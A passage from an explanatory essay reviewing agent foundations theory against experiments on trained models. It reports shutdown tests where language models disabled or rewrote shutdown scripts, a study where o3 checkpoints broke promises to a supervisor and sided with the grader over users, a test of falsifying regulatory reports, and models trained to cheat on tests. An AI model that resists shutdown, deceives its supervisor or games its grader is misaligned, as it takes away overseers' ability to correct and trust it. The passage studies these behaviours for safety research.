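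Self-distrust can also sustain itself. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (Vazquez Nuñez, 2026) treats an agent at different times as a series of players who share one reward. Suppose the agent can choose an option worth 3, 2 or 0 each day, and each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's. The agent chooses 2 every day and expects that if it ever chooses anything else, it will choose 0 from then on. It therefore expects a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 if it chooses 2 today, but only 3 if it chooses 3. So it keeps choosing 2, and its beliefs about what it will do are correct at every step, even though choosing 3 every day would be worth 6.

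This pattern depends on a threat that the agent might not carry out. If it chose 3 one day, it would gain nothing by choosing 0 the next. Vazquez Nuñez suggests that the threat is credible only if distrust is part of the agent's self-image, and conjectures that a better self-image could replace calculations about what later selves will do. Nobody has yet stated that conjecture precisely enough to prove it.

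## Do the theorems describe trained neural networks?

Most of the theorems are about agents that are optimal, coherent or within a known distance of the best achievable result. Training doesn't guarantee any of these properties. It starts from the network's existing behavior, makes behavior that earned reward more likely, and ends when the developers stop it. After Floreano and Mondada added obstacles to their arena, the optimal policy still included recharging, but the robot they trained didn't recharge reliably. A theorem about optimal policies would still be true in such a case, but it wouldn't describe the trained robot.

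### What reward does to a network

Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained agent doesn't in general want reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the network takes an action a in a situation s and receives a reward R, and a program then changes the weights w by

Δw = η · R · ∇<sub>w</sub> log π<sub>w</sub>(a | s)

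Here π<sub>w</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, ∇<sub>w</sub> is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest, and η is a small number that keeps each change small. The reward only scales the change. The network need not observe the reward, and nothing in the formula makes reward the network's goal. A robot that earns a point for each delivery could learn to deliver parcels, to drive to the office or to collect points, since all three would have scored well in training.

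The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer whose task was to eat pizza would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner expected reinforcement learning not to produce such agents, and in 2023 limited the essay to methods like the one above, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a learned model of the environment. Even these methods could produce a network that plans for reward, since a good planner would get a lot of it. But whether a particular network does this doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

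This view undercuts the simplest way of applying Turner's own theorems, which count the reward functions that make an action optimal. If a trained network's goals differ from its reward function, the count is little help in predicting what the network will do. Turner later made the related objection that we can't predict what an agent will do from facts about which plans would work unless we assume something about how it picks plans.

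Turner has since given up one of the essay's arguments, that reward could hardly become a network's main goal because the network wouldn't know about reward early in training. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their reasoning about it from the start. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce a reward optimizer. Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

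Networks can approach the optimal policy with enough training, but they may pass through other policies on the way. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent that learns to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Next it learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in the last stage. Its regret fell and its policy grew more complex in steps, as the theory behind the experiment predicted.

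In the middle stage, an observer who saw only episodes with the cheese in the corner would have concluded that the agent wanted cheese. But the agent's regret over all the episodes was still high, so a theorem about low-regret agents would not yet have applied.

### Do preferences become more coherent?

If incoherence is a disadvantage, more capable systems should have more consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether a single utility function could account for a language model's choices across many scenarios, and found that more capable models appeared to have more coherent preferences.

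A model that answered at random would fail this check. Three outcomes give three pairwise choices, which can come out in eight ways. Two of the eight are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, or the reverse. The model would therefore have circular preferences in a quarter of all triples, and no utility function can represent circular preferences. The researchers also ask whether models rank gambles by expected utility.

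The coherence arguments predict this trend, but it may have a different cause. Language models learn from human writing, and a more capable model continues text more consistently. It could become coherent this way without ever having lost anything through incoherence.

The trend is also weak evidence about completeness, the axiom that Thornley and Wentworth disagree about. If a model has to pick one of two options every time, "no preference" isn't an available answer. An even split between A and B could mean indifference or a preferential gap, and a fitted utility function represents both as indifference. Adding a small bonus to one option would help distinguish the two.

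These are also stated preferences. A model that picks saving a forest over saving a factory when asked might not act on that preference when it has tools and a job to do. *Utility Engineering* treats the preferences as emergent values that developers need to study and control, and warns that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough. This view may be right, but showing that requires experiments on what models do.

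### What networks contain

Richens and colleagues found some support for their theorem about world models in small trained agents. Nobody can directly check whether a large language model meets the theorem's premise, because the premise covers every goal up to a certain depth.

The prediction that agents good at the same tasks will have matching internal states is easier to examine in large networks. Nayebi's theorem allows the translation between those states to be arbitrarily complicated, but Nayebi reports that in modern deep networks it is at most linear, meaning that each number in one network's state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the other's. An observer could estimate those weights from examples, but could not realistically learn an arbitrary translation that way.

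This regularity is stronger than the theorem predicts, so the theorem can't fully explain it. Similar designs and training data might make networks resemble each other, whatever their tasks require. To find out how much of the resemblance is due to the tasks, researchers would have to compare networks that do the same tasks but differ in design and data.

### Shutdown tests

Several research groups have given language models a series of small tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled or rewrote the shutdown script and kept working. When the researchers stated more clearly that the model should allow the shutdown even if this left tasks unfinished, the interference became much rarer in some tests, though it didn't disappear in all of them.

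One explanation is that a model trying to finish its jobs has an instrumental reason to stay switched on. The other is that the instructions were confusing. The model had orders to complete the jobs and a notice about a shutdown, but no indication of which took priority, and it may have treated the shutdown script as one more technical obstacle.

The effect of clearer instructions fits the second explanation and is evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake. But the two explanations are compatible. A model that takes its goal to be "finish every job" has an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, and it loses that reason once it understands the goal as "finish unless someone stops you". The theorems about incentives give the right answer for each goal, but they don't determine which goal a given prompt produces in a given model, and the result of the test depends on that.

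### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can run something like Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test on a trained language model by changing what it believes about the effects of its actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure "reward-seeking", which is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers in training.

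A model whose goal is to please its grader usually behaves like one whose goal is to help its users, because the grader rewards helpful answers. To separate the two goals, Højmark and colleagues train one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides in which the grader prefers one way of writing a Python loop and users prefer another. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then have both copies write code.

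If R<sub>1</sub> is how often a style appears when the grader supposedly likes it and users don't, and R<sub>2</sub> is how often it appears when the preferences are the other way round, the score is

log[R<sub>1</sub> / (1 − R<sub>1</sub>)] − log[R<sub>2</sub> / (1 − R<sub>2</sub>)]

A positive score means the model agrees with the grader. Using odds instead of percentages keeps the score meaningful for styles that a model almost always or almost never uses.

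Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so and submitted code in the style that users preferred. Documents that describe only the grader don't work either, because a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership approved of the law, and adopted the style.

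To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it measured the version trained to please users as leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that version's training, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Such a bias matters less when comparing earlier and later stages of the same model than when interpreting a single measurement.

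In their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 altered versions of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the other party was users, the leadership or European law. Scores changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on others.

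They also tested a higher-stakes choice. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
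|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as in the 87% condition. So it had already learned to deceive its supervisor before reading the documents, and it mostly stopped when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

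Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader than the originals. On average, coding style shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and by 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning with an automatic grader always makes a model seek reward. It isn't strong evidence against the o3 result, because it comes from a course project on one model.

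None of this quite refutes Turner. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task both does the task and gets the reward, so the experiment doesn't separate the two goals as the pizza example does. Højmark and colleagues give one transcript that does. A user asked for an odd number, a block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader. They selected that transcript for its clarity. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in about 40% of transcripts, which is often but not "reliably". The method also can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, such as avoiding further modification.

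There is also some evidence from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations of environments that are easier and harder to cheat in, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is roughly what one would expect from the selection theorems, since a model whose score depends on the grader does better if it keeps track of the grader.

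### Which traits spread in training

The o3 experiment shows that a trait became more common but doesn't explain why. Several papers from late 2026 borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology for this purpose. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success:

T<sub>t+1</sub> − T<sub>t</sub> = Cov(ω<sub>t</sub>, s)

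T<sub>t</sub> is the average level of the trait at step t, and s is the trait score of a particular answer. The step multiplies that answer's probability by ω<sub>t</sub>. The full equation has another term for traits that change as they are passed on, which is zero here because each answer's trait score is fixed.

Suppose a model sometimes mentions the grader in its reasoning, and training rewards only correct answers. One training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely.

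| Answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, mentions the grader | 30% | 36% |
| Correct, doesn't mention it | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong, mentions the grader | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, doesn't mention it | 40% | 32% |

Mentions of the grader rise from 40% to 44%, though nobody rewarded them, because they were more common among correct answers than among wrong ones. If they had been equally common in both, the step would have left the total at 40%. The simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* keep the rewards the same and vary only which answers carry the trait. The trait's curve changes between runs while the reward's curve stays the same, so developers can't tell from a rising reward which traits are rising with it.

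*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for the probability π of a single response τ to a prompt Q:

Δπ(τ | Q) = η · π(τ | Q) · f(τ) + noise

This has the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. The growth of a response τ depends on how common it already is and on its fitness, f. Fitness is the sum of the effects of the other responses the model is trained on. A response to another prompt contributes more if the model gives it often, if it scores well above average, and if learning from it carries over to τ.

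A strategy's growth during training depends on how common it already is, so the starting point matters. The research group Geodesic calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. Suppose two strategies each earn more reward than a model's usual one, and the odds of the model using either instead of the usual one double every 100 updates. A strategy that starts at odds of 1 to 8 reaches even odds after 300 updates. One that starts at 1 to 1,024 takes 1,000 updates, and by then the usual strategy may have improved so much that the new one has no advantage left. Optimality theorems don't account for these effects, because they compare policies only by how well they perform.

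Carry-over between tasks matters even more for reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces "trait selection decomposition", a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

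As a rough example, suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind is reinforced 1,000 times. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced 10 times, but a strategy that works on all of them is still reinforced 1,000 times. Working out what the grader rewards is such a strategy, provided that the model can do it and that practice on one task carries over to the others.

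The prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking also applies to other strategies that work across many tasks. Working out what the user wants earns just as much reward wherever the grader rewards what users want, and so does reading carefully. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related point, that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible but carry different risks. Which strategy spreads will depend on how common each is at the start and on how often the grader rewards something that users would not want. Adding variety to training is a standard remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, but here it could make matters worse if the grader's mistakes are similar across tasks.

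These equations are as abstract as anything in agent foundations, but they still depend on mechanism, because the carry-over between two tasks depends on the network and its earlier training. So far, researchers have to measure that carry-over.

### Which predictions held up?

Experiments can test whether trained networks meet a theorem's premises or behave as if they did, but they can't refute a proof. The best-supported prediction is that competent agents contain recoverable information about their environment. More capable language models also seem to have more coherent stated preferences, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives.

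The idea that fails most clearly is that a system trained on reward must, by definition, have reward as its goal. The formula for the weights doesn't imply this, Claude almost never edited its reward function, and the Olmo 3 result suggests that even a milder concern with the grader doesn't always develop. The o3 run shows that such a concern can develop without anyone intending it.

The power-seeking theorems haven't had a fair test, because nobody has said precisely what they predict about a trained network. They cover most rearrangements of a reward function, or goals drawn at random, and no one knows how the goals that training produces are distributed. They are consistent both with a model that resists shutdown and with one that complies. The coherence arguments also leave open how capable a system must be before its preferences should fit a utility function, and over which outcomes.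 The prediction about varied training is much easier to test, because researchers can hold the amount of computing constant, change the number of environments and count how often the model sides with its grader.

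## Can agents be understood without experiments?

Researchers learned much of what they know about o3's motives by running it thousands of times. Altair instead spends the working day reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems. In an August 2025 essay, Altair defends this approach by arguing that agency doesn't depend on materials, and that powerful agents don't exist yet and are too dangerous to build just for study. Altair adds that existing AI models don't display the phenomenon in question.

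Altair also thinks that researchers lack understanding rather than data. Early chemists could see how substances behaved but didn't know the laws behind it, and everyday observation could never have told them which laws were right. People who study AI, by contrast, know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but have to work out what follows from them, such as what fraction of systems will converge on the same instrumental goals. If so, the answers are already implicit in what people know, just as the axioms of arithmetic settle many conjectures that nobody has proved.

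The point about materials doesn't fully support Altair's conclusion. If a fact holds for agents of every kind, experimenters can test it on whichever kind is easiest to study. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. Ngo thinks that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on AI.

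Knowing the laws isn't always enough, either. Mateusz Bagiński, commenting on Altair's essay, suggests that agents may be more like the complex systems biologists study, where people can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. Observation can also show theorists what to prove. For example, an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists first found this pattern, called Kleiber's law, in measurements, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body.

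### What Turing knew

Altair models the work on the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove what computers can and can't do without experimenting on one. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have done this, because nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have, if they had thought the world depended on it. More recently, theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone had built the hardware.

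The essay describes Alan Turing as someone with considerable experience of computers who wanted to build better ones. Two readers, gjm and dsj, questioned this. Turing's practical work on machines came after his theory, and his 1936 paper was about a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether there is a mechanical procedure for deciding if any given statement is provable. Altair replied that the description was only an impression and welcomed the doubt.

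The correction partly helps Altair's case. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations, and Turing analysed what such a person does with a pencil and squared paper. Anyone who had done long division had the relevant experience. Altair likewise thinks that decades of living among people, together with long discussions with other researchers, provide enough experience of agents. But Turing also had a precise question and could tell when he had answered it. Researchers in the agent foundations programme have many questions and often can't say what would count as an answer.

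Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in ways that looked quite different, then proved that their definitions all pick out the same functions. This was good evidence, without any experiment, that they had found the right concept. Definitions of agency don't agree like this. The thermostat, for example, got the highest possible MEG score but failed the adaptation test. In the discussion under Altair's essay, an anonymous critic argues that computation may be a "one-off", since few intuitive ideas have such a neat formal version. That may be right, but it is too early to be sure. In 1934, Kurt Gödel still thought Church's definition of computation was unsatisfactory.

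The critic adds that people need experience even to know when a theorem about computation matters. Under the usual standard of efficiency, which logical induction also uses for traders, an algorithm that takes 10<sup>30</sup> × n steps on an input of length n is efficient and one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps is not. Yet the second is faster for every input up to length 106, and at that length both would take millions of years on the fastest computers. The classification is correct, but it would mislead anyone choosing between the two algorithms.

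Altair's other examples are weaker because the scientists in them had data to work from. Cosmologists developed a precise theory of the early universe without being able to intervene in it, but they could observe it with telescopes. Nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try, but they had already measured how neutrons behave in smaller piles of uranium and graphite. The equivalent for a theory of powerful agents would be measurements of weaker ones.

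### How often does an elegant model fit?

The critic's main objection is that elegant models of complex systems are easy to invent but rarely fit those systems. We hear about the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Proving theorems about a model doesn't show that it fits, because theorems follow just as rigorously from a model that fits nothing.

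Suppose one elegant model in 1,000 fits its subject, and every model that fits passes an experimental test, but so does one in 100 of those that don't fit. A model that passes has a 9% chance of fitting. If it passes a second, independent test, the chance rises to 91%. Proving another theorem about an untested model leaves its chance at 0.1%, unless the theorem implies something that people can compare with the world.

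Another reader, aysja, replied that many of the best ideas in science came from thinking, including Galileo's account of relative motion, Einstein's account of simultaneity, and information theory. Erwin Schrödinger predicted that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal" before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Aysja added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that scientists accepted these ideas only after checking them, and that an experiment succeeds if it rules something out.

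Altair and the critic both seem right, since one is discussing where ideas come from and the other when to believe them. Altair's replies come closer to the critic's view than the essay did. They explain that "experiments" meant things like training a network, not every kind of contact with reality, and that Altair constantly worries about whether an assumption is realistic. After about three years, Altair had no theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check yet, and there might not be for a few more years.

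The remaining disagreement is largely about when to start testing. Waiting is risky because theorists choose their definitions early and may build on them for years before finding out they chose badly. Early checks are also getting easier to run. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a colleague of David Lorell, who worked on natural latents, reports that Anthropic's coding assistant can quickly write simple empirical tests and usually tests what they asked for.

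Cognitive scientists already combine ideal theory with frequent testing. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) analyses their method, "bounded rational analysis", in which researchers calculate the best possible behaviour for a task and compare it with what people do. They use the gap to guess at a limitation, such as poor memory, then calculate the best behaviour for someone with that limitation and compare again.

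Suppose people take the parcel robot's place, pass the notice board about the lift, and later bet on whether the lift will come. With perfect memory they would win 90% of their bets, and with no memory 50%. If they win 70%, the perfect-memory model is wrong, but a model in which they remember the board half the time fits. Fleig-Goldstein argues that researchers should start from the more rational model because it is easier to refute. The perfect-memory model allows only a 90% win rate, whereas a model with adjustable memory allows anything from 50% to 90%.

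### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell, another commenter, compares agent foundations to string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Critics such as the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder complain that string theorists have chosen a subject nobody can test, since the strings could be detected only at energies far higher than any experiment can reach. Showell thinks agent foundations researchers do the same by studying idealised superintelligent systems, and that they use people and existing AI models only as targets to fit their theoretical models to.

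Altair called this a misconception and said the aim is to understand agency in general, with a theory that makes "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". Showell answered that idealised superintelligence was the method rather than the goal, and asked to see the predictions. Altair denied that this was the usual method, citing Garrabrant, Demski, Ngo, Wentworth and Turner.

Cole Wyeth offered as an example an earlier prediction that language models, like Solomonoff's ideal predictor, would be reasonably good at continuing sequences produced by random programs, without any extra training for the task. They apparently are. Wyeth described the link to theory as very loose, and it is, because a system trained on enough varied text might be good at this for other reasons. Still, the prediction could have failed. Agents are also easier to experiment on than the strings of string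 theory, because they come in many sizes. Researchers have already compared the theorem about world models with small trained networks.

Altair's reply to Showell is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that experiments on existing models would be useless because those models don't display the phenomenon. If they don't display it, a theory of the phenomenon should predict little about them. The critic similarly argues that researchers can test the theory now if it covers people and present-day models, and asks why anyone would expect it to cover the first dangerous AI systems if it covers neither. Nate Soares, whom the critic quotes, expects the first artificial minds to be a "spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

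On the most charitable reading, a finished theory would cover weak and messy agents as well as powerful ones, but too little of it exists to test. Altair could then drop the claim about existing models, which has become harder to defend since the experiments on o3 and its grader.

### Momentum or fitness?

How much theorists can prove about agents depends on what kind of thing agency is. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Ngo described a mindset in September 2018 called "realism about rationality", in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact statements about it. Evolutionary fitness is also a useful concept, but no biologist can write a short equation that calculates it from an organism's traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and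 its surroundings.

Ngo was a sceptic at the time, and thought that both human minds and neural networks looked too messy for a simple theory. One reader defended the realists by comparing them to early astronomers who believed that planets move in circles. Those astronomers were wrong, but they were closer to the truth than anyone who thought that planets follow no simple rule. Ngo replied that planets are unusually easy to formalise, and that a sociologist studying what makes people happy, or an investor trying to predict which companies will succeed, will learn more from trial and observation than from elegant equations.

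Abram Demski accepted that agency is more like fitness but didn't find this discouraging, because biologists have built a powerful theory around fitness. A good example is the Price equation, which researchers now use to study training. The equation is exact, but someone has to supply the fitnesses. For the model that mentions its grader, we could calculate the rise in mentions only because we already knew how common they were among correct and wrong answers. A theory of agents could be just as mathematical and still depend on measurement.

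Daniel Filan, who leaned towards realism, expected a theory of limited reasoners to be about as neat as electromagnetism. He noted that applying electromagnetism, too, requires facts about particular materials.

Another sceptic in the discussion was more worried about precision. Programmers can build a search engine on a programming language, the language on machine code and the machine code on logic gates, because each layer almost never fails. A chain of ten steps holds 99.9% of the time if each step holds 99.99% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each step holds 90% of the time. A rough theory can therefore support a step or two of reasoning about a real system, but a long deduction from it needs checking along the way.

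Vanessa Kosoy argued that we should expect a simple theory of minds even though individual minds are complicated. Similarly, a theory of which coastlines a planet can have might be fairly simple, although nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy's theory would cover all possible minds, with human minds as one case. This is a good reason to look for general laws, but it also implies limits on what they can do. Kosoy compares them to computational complexity theory, from which programmers can learn what guarantees to expect but not how to write the best program.

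According to a comment under Altair's essay, Ngo's position has since changed "dramatically" to something very close to realism, and Ngo would now treat sociology and ethics much more like physics as well.

### A new paradigm or a patchwork?

In February 2026 Ngo argued the realist side against Wyeth. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) objects to the title's claim, a common slogan among agent foundations researchers. Wyeth is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word. Statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields already share powerful concepts such as probability, and probably supply most of what an account of agency needs. It is hard for one person to learn enough about each field to see how they connect, and Wyeth doesn't claim to have done so.

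Wyeth compares agency to life. Evolution and thermodynamic limits apply to every organism, and nearly all organisms store their genes in DNA, but they survive by many different mechanisms. Agents may similarly share problems and limits without any single elegant theory explaining how they all work.

Ngo replied that the slogan doesn't mean researchers have no paradigm. They have one, the maximisation of expected utility, and its anomalies suggest that a much better one exists. Physicists before Einstein could also have said that their equations for space and time made accurate predictions. Ngo therefore advises researchers to pursue the clearest anomalies instead of whatever looks most useful. The many candidates include an ideal reasoner's inability to be unsure of a digit of π and AIXI's inability to foresee the end of its own reasoning.

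Wyeth thinks that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and doesn't expect a very clean theory of agents with limited time and memory. Different flaws may need different models. Ngo conceded that the argument from anomalies assumes that a clean theory exists. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth answered that this requirement restricts what such a theory could look like, but doesn't show that one exists.

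Wyeth has the stronger argument in that exchange, and the results so far do look like a patchwork. Logical induction, reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism each address a different difficulty and leave others open.

But a field can also look like a patchwork before a breakthrough. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, pointed out that after Linnaeus classified the species, biologists could have felt well informed while having no idea what Darwin would add. Wyeth wondered whether Lamarck's theory of evolution would have wrongly counted as mature by the same standard, but suspects that our understanding of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800.

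The comparison with life weakens the case for studying agents without experiments. Darwin spent years examining specimens, and later biologists discovered the role of DNA through laboratory work.

### What the older disciplines leave out

If existing fields already explain most of agency, a separate theory may have little to add. The coherence arguments come from economics and statistics, the internal model principle from control theory, and regret from decision theory and learning theory. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a review of the book *The Irrational Decision*, describes how a mathematical idea of rationality took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. The reviewer thinks this approach works by restating complex problems in terms its methods can handle, and that the results are excellent when the restatement fits the problem and terrible when it doesn't. Agent foundations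 has inherited these methods, and with them the risk of restating a problem badly.

What the programme adds comes mostly from dropping assumptions that the older disciplines usually make.

| Discipline | Usual assumption | Question that arises without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory and economics | The agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs | How sure should it be of a digit of π that it hasn't calculated? |
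| Game theory | Players can't read each other's reasoning | When will two programs that read each other's code cooperate? |
| Control theory | An engineer has set the target | What must an agent contain to reach many different targets? |
| Learning theory | One of the learner's hypotheses is true | How can it learn about a world too complex to describe? |

Specialists in these disciplines also relax the assumptions. Economists have long studied people with limited time and attention, and statisticians study what happens when every model is wrong. The programme is more distinctive in combining the problems, as Demski and Garrabrant do with Emmy. Economists and control engineers have had little reason to ask how an agent can trust a successor it designs, because the agents they study, such as customers and thermostats, do not design successors.

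The theory also lacks a full account of agents made of other agents, such as companies and countries. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for mathematics that treats the group and its members as the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't do this, because a contract is not an agent. Wentworth and Lorell's example of two pizza eaters comes closer, since the eaters' contract makes the pair act as if it had preferences of its own.

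The programme also has a rival with similar aims in active inference, a field that began in neuroscience. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says its supporters claim to have an extremely general theory of agency in living systems. If they are right, the general theory of agents could come from neuroscience.

Researchers in the programme disagree about its scope. Altair's agenda mostly excludes learning theory (*Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, 2025), while Kosoy's is built on it. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* raises the question of whether the programme should keep its unusual form or become more like an ordinary academic field.

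Wyeth sees a deeper reason why the field's borders are hard to draw. Agents invent theories, so a full theory of agents would keep absorbing those theories. If it includes probability, it is unclear why it shouldn't include the rest of statistics. Benson-Tilsen would limit the core of the theory to features that minds tend to converge on, that determine the minds' eventual effects, and that minds would keep if they could change themselves. That would give the theory a subject that no older discipline has claimed. But nobody has seen a mind freely change itself, so for now people can only argue about which features it would keep.

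## Does building safe AI depend on this theory?

Even if agents have a theory of their own, engineers may not need it to build safe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they do need it in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but not calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso wants to point a rocket at the Moon and let the pilot steer. Beth, who works at a mathematics institute, warns that nobody knows what path would take a rocket there, and that it may not involve pointing the nose at the Moon.

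In a fictional dialogue, Beth's institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she thinks anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. Newton's laws provide the answer. A ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres. If there were no air, a ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second would therefore never get any closer to the ground. A rocket with its engines off obeys the same rule, so solving the problem helps explain how rockets move, though it leaves out nearly everything that makes them hard to build. MIRI hoped that studying its puzzles about successors and unproved theorems would help explain AI in the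 same way.

Soares uses an example from software to argue that builders may need the right concepts early. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the front. The decision looked minor at the time, but if the zero is missing, a program can keep reading into whatever data comes next, and this is still a major source of security flaws. Soares thinks that the early design of an advanced AI will involve many chances to make mistakes that look just as minor, and that builders who are confused about how the system reasons can't tell which ones matter.

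*An extended rocket alignment analogy* grants that mechanics would have been useful for getting to the Moon but points out that engineers had to solve many other problems too. Soares allowed for this in an earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which treats reaching escape velocity safely and choosing a landing site as separate jobs from working out how to get there.

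The argument depends more on Beth's reply when Alfonso proposes to keep the Moon in view and steer back whenever the rocket drifts. She suspects that steering fins will stop working high up. If she is wrong, the engineers can manage without her. For AI, the equivalent of steering is finding and fixing each system's faults before building a stronger one. The dialogue doesn't explain why that would fail, but MIRI's reason is that a capable agent with the wrong goal would have an incentive to hide its faults or resist correction.

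### Dewey's review

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. Open Philanthropy had already given MIRI a grant and spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research. Dewey settled for a simple argument that people who don't know what they are doing will make many mistakes, and that even a minor mistake in an advanced system could be catastrophic.

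Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how a system should reason, and for much the same reasons. He also agreed that people should be very worried if they had no description of what an advanced system was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's research would supply that description, because he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to fix a real AI system or to design one that avoided a problem.

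The research also had few supporters among AI researchers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had helped review five of the papers, and the reviews suggested that other technical work would reduce the risks more. Dewey knew that good research can lack supporters. He considered MIRI's work on decision theory a very significant advance in philosophy, though few philosophers had taken it up.

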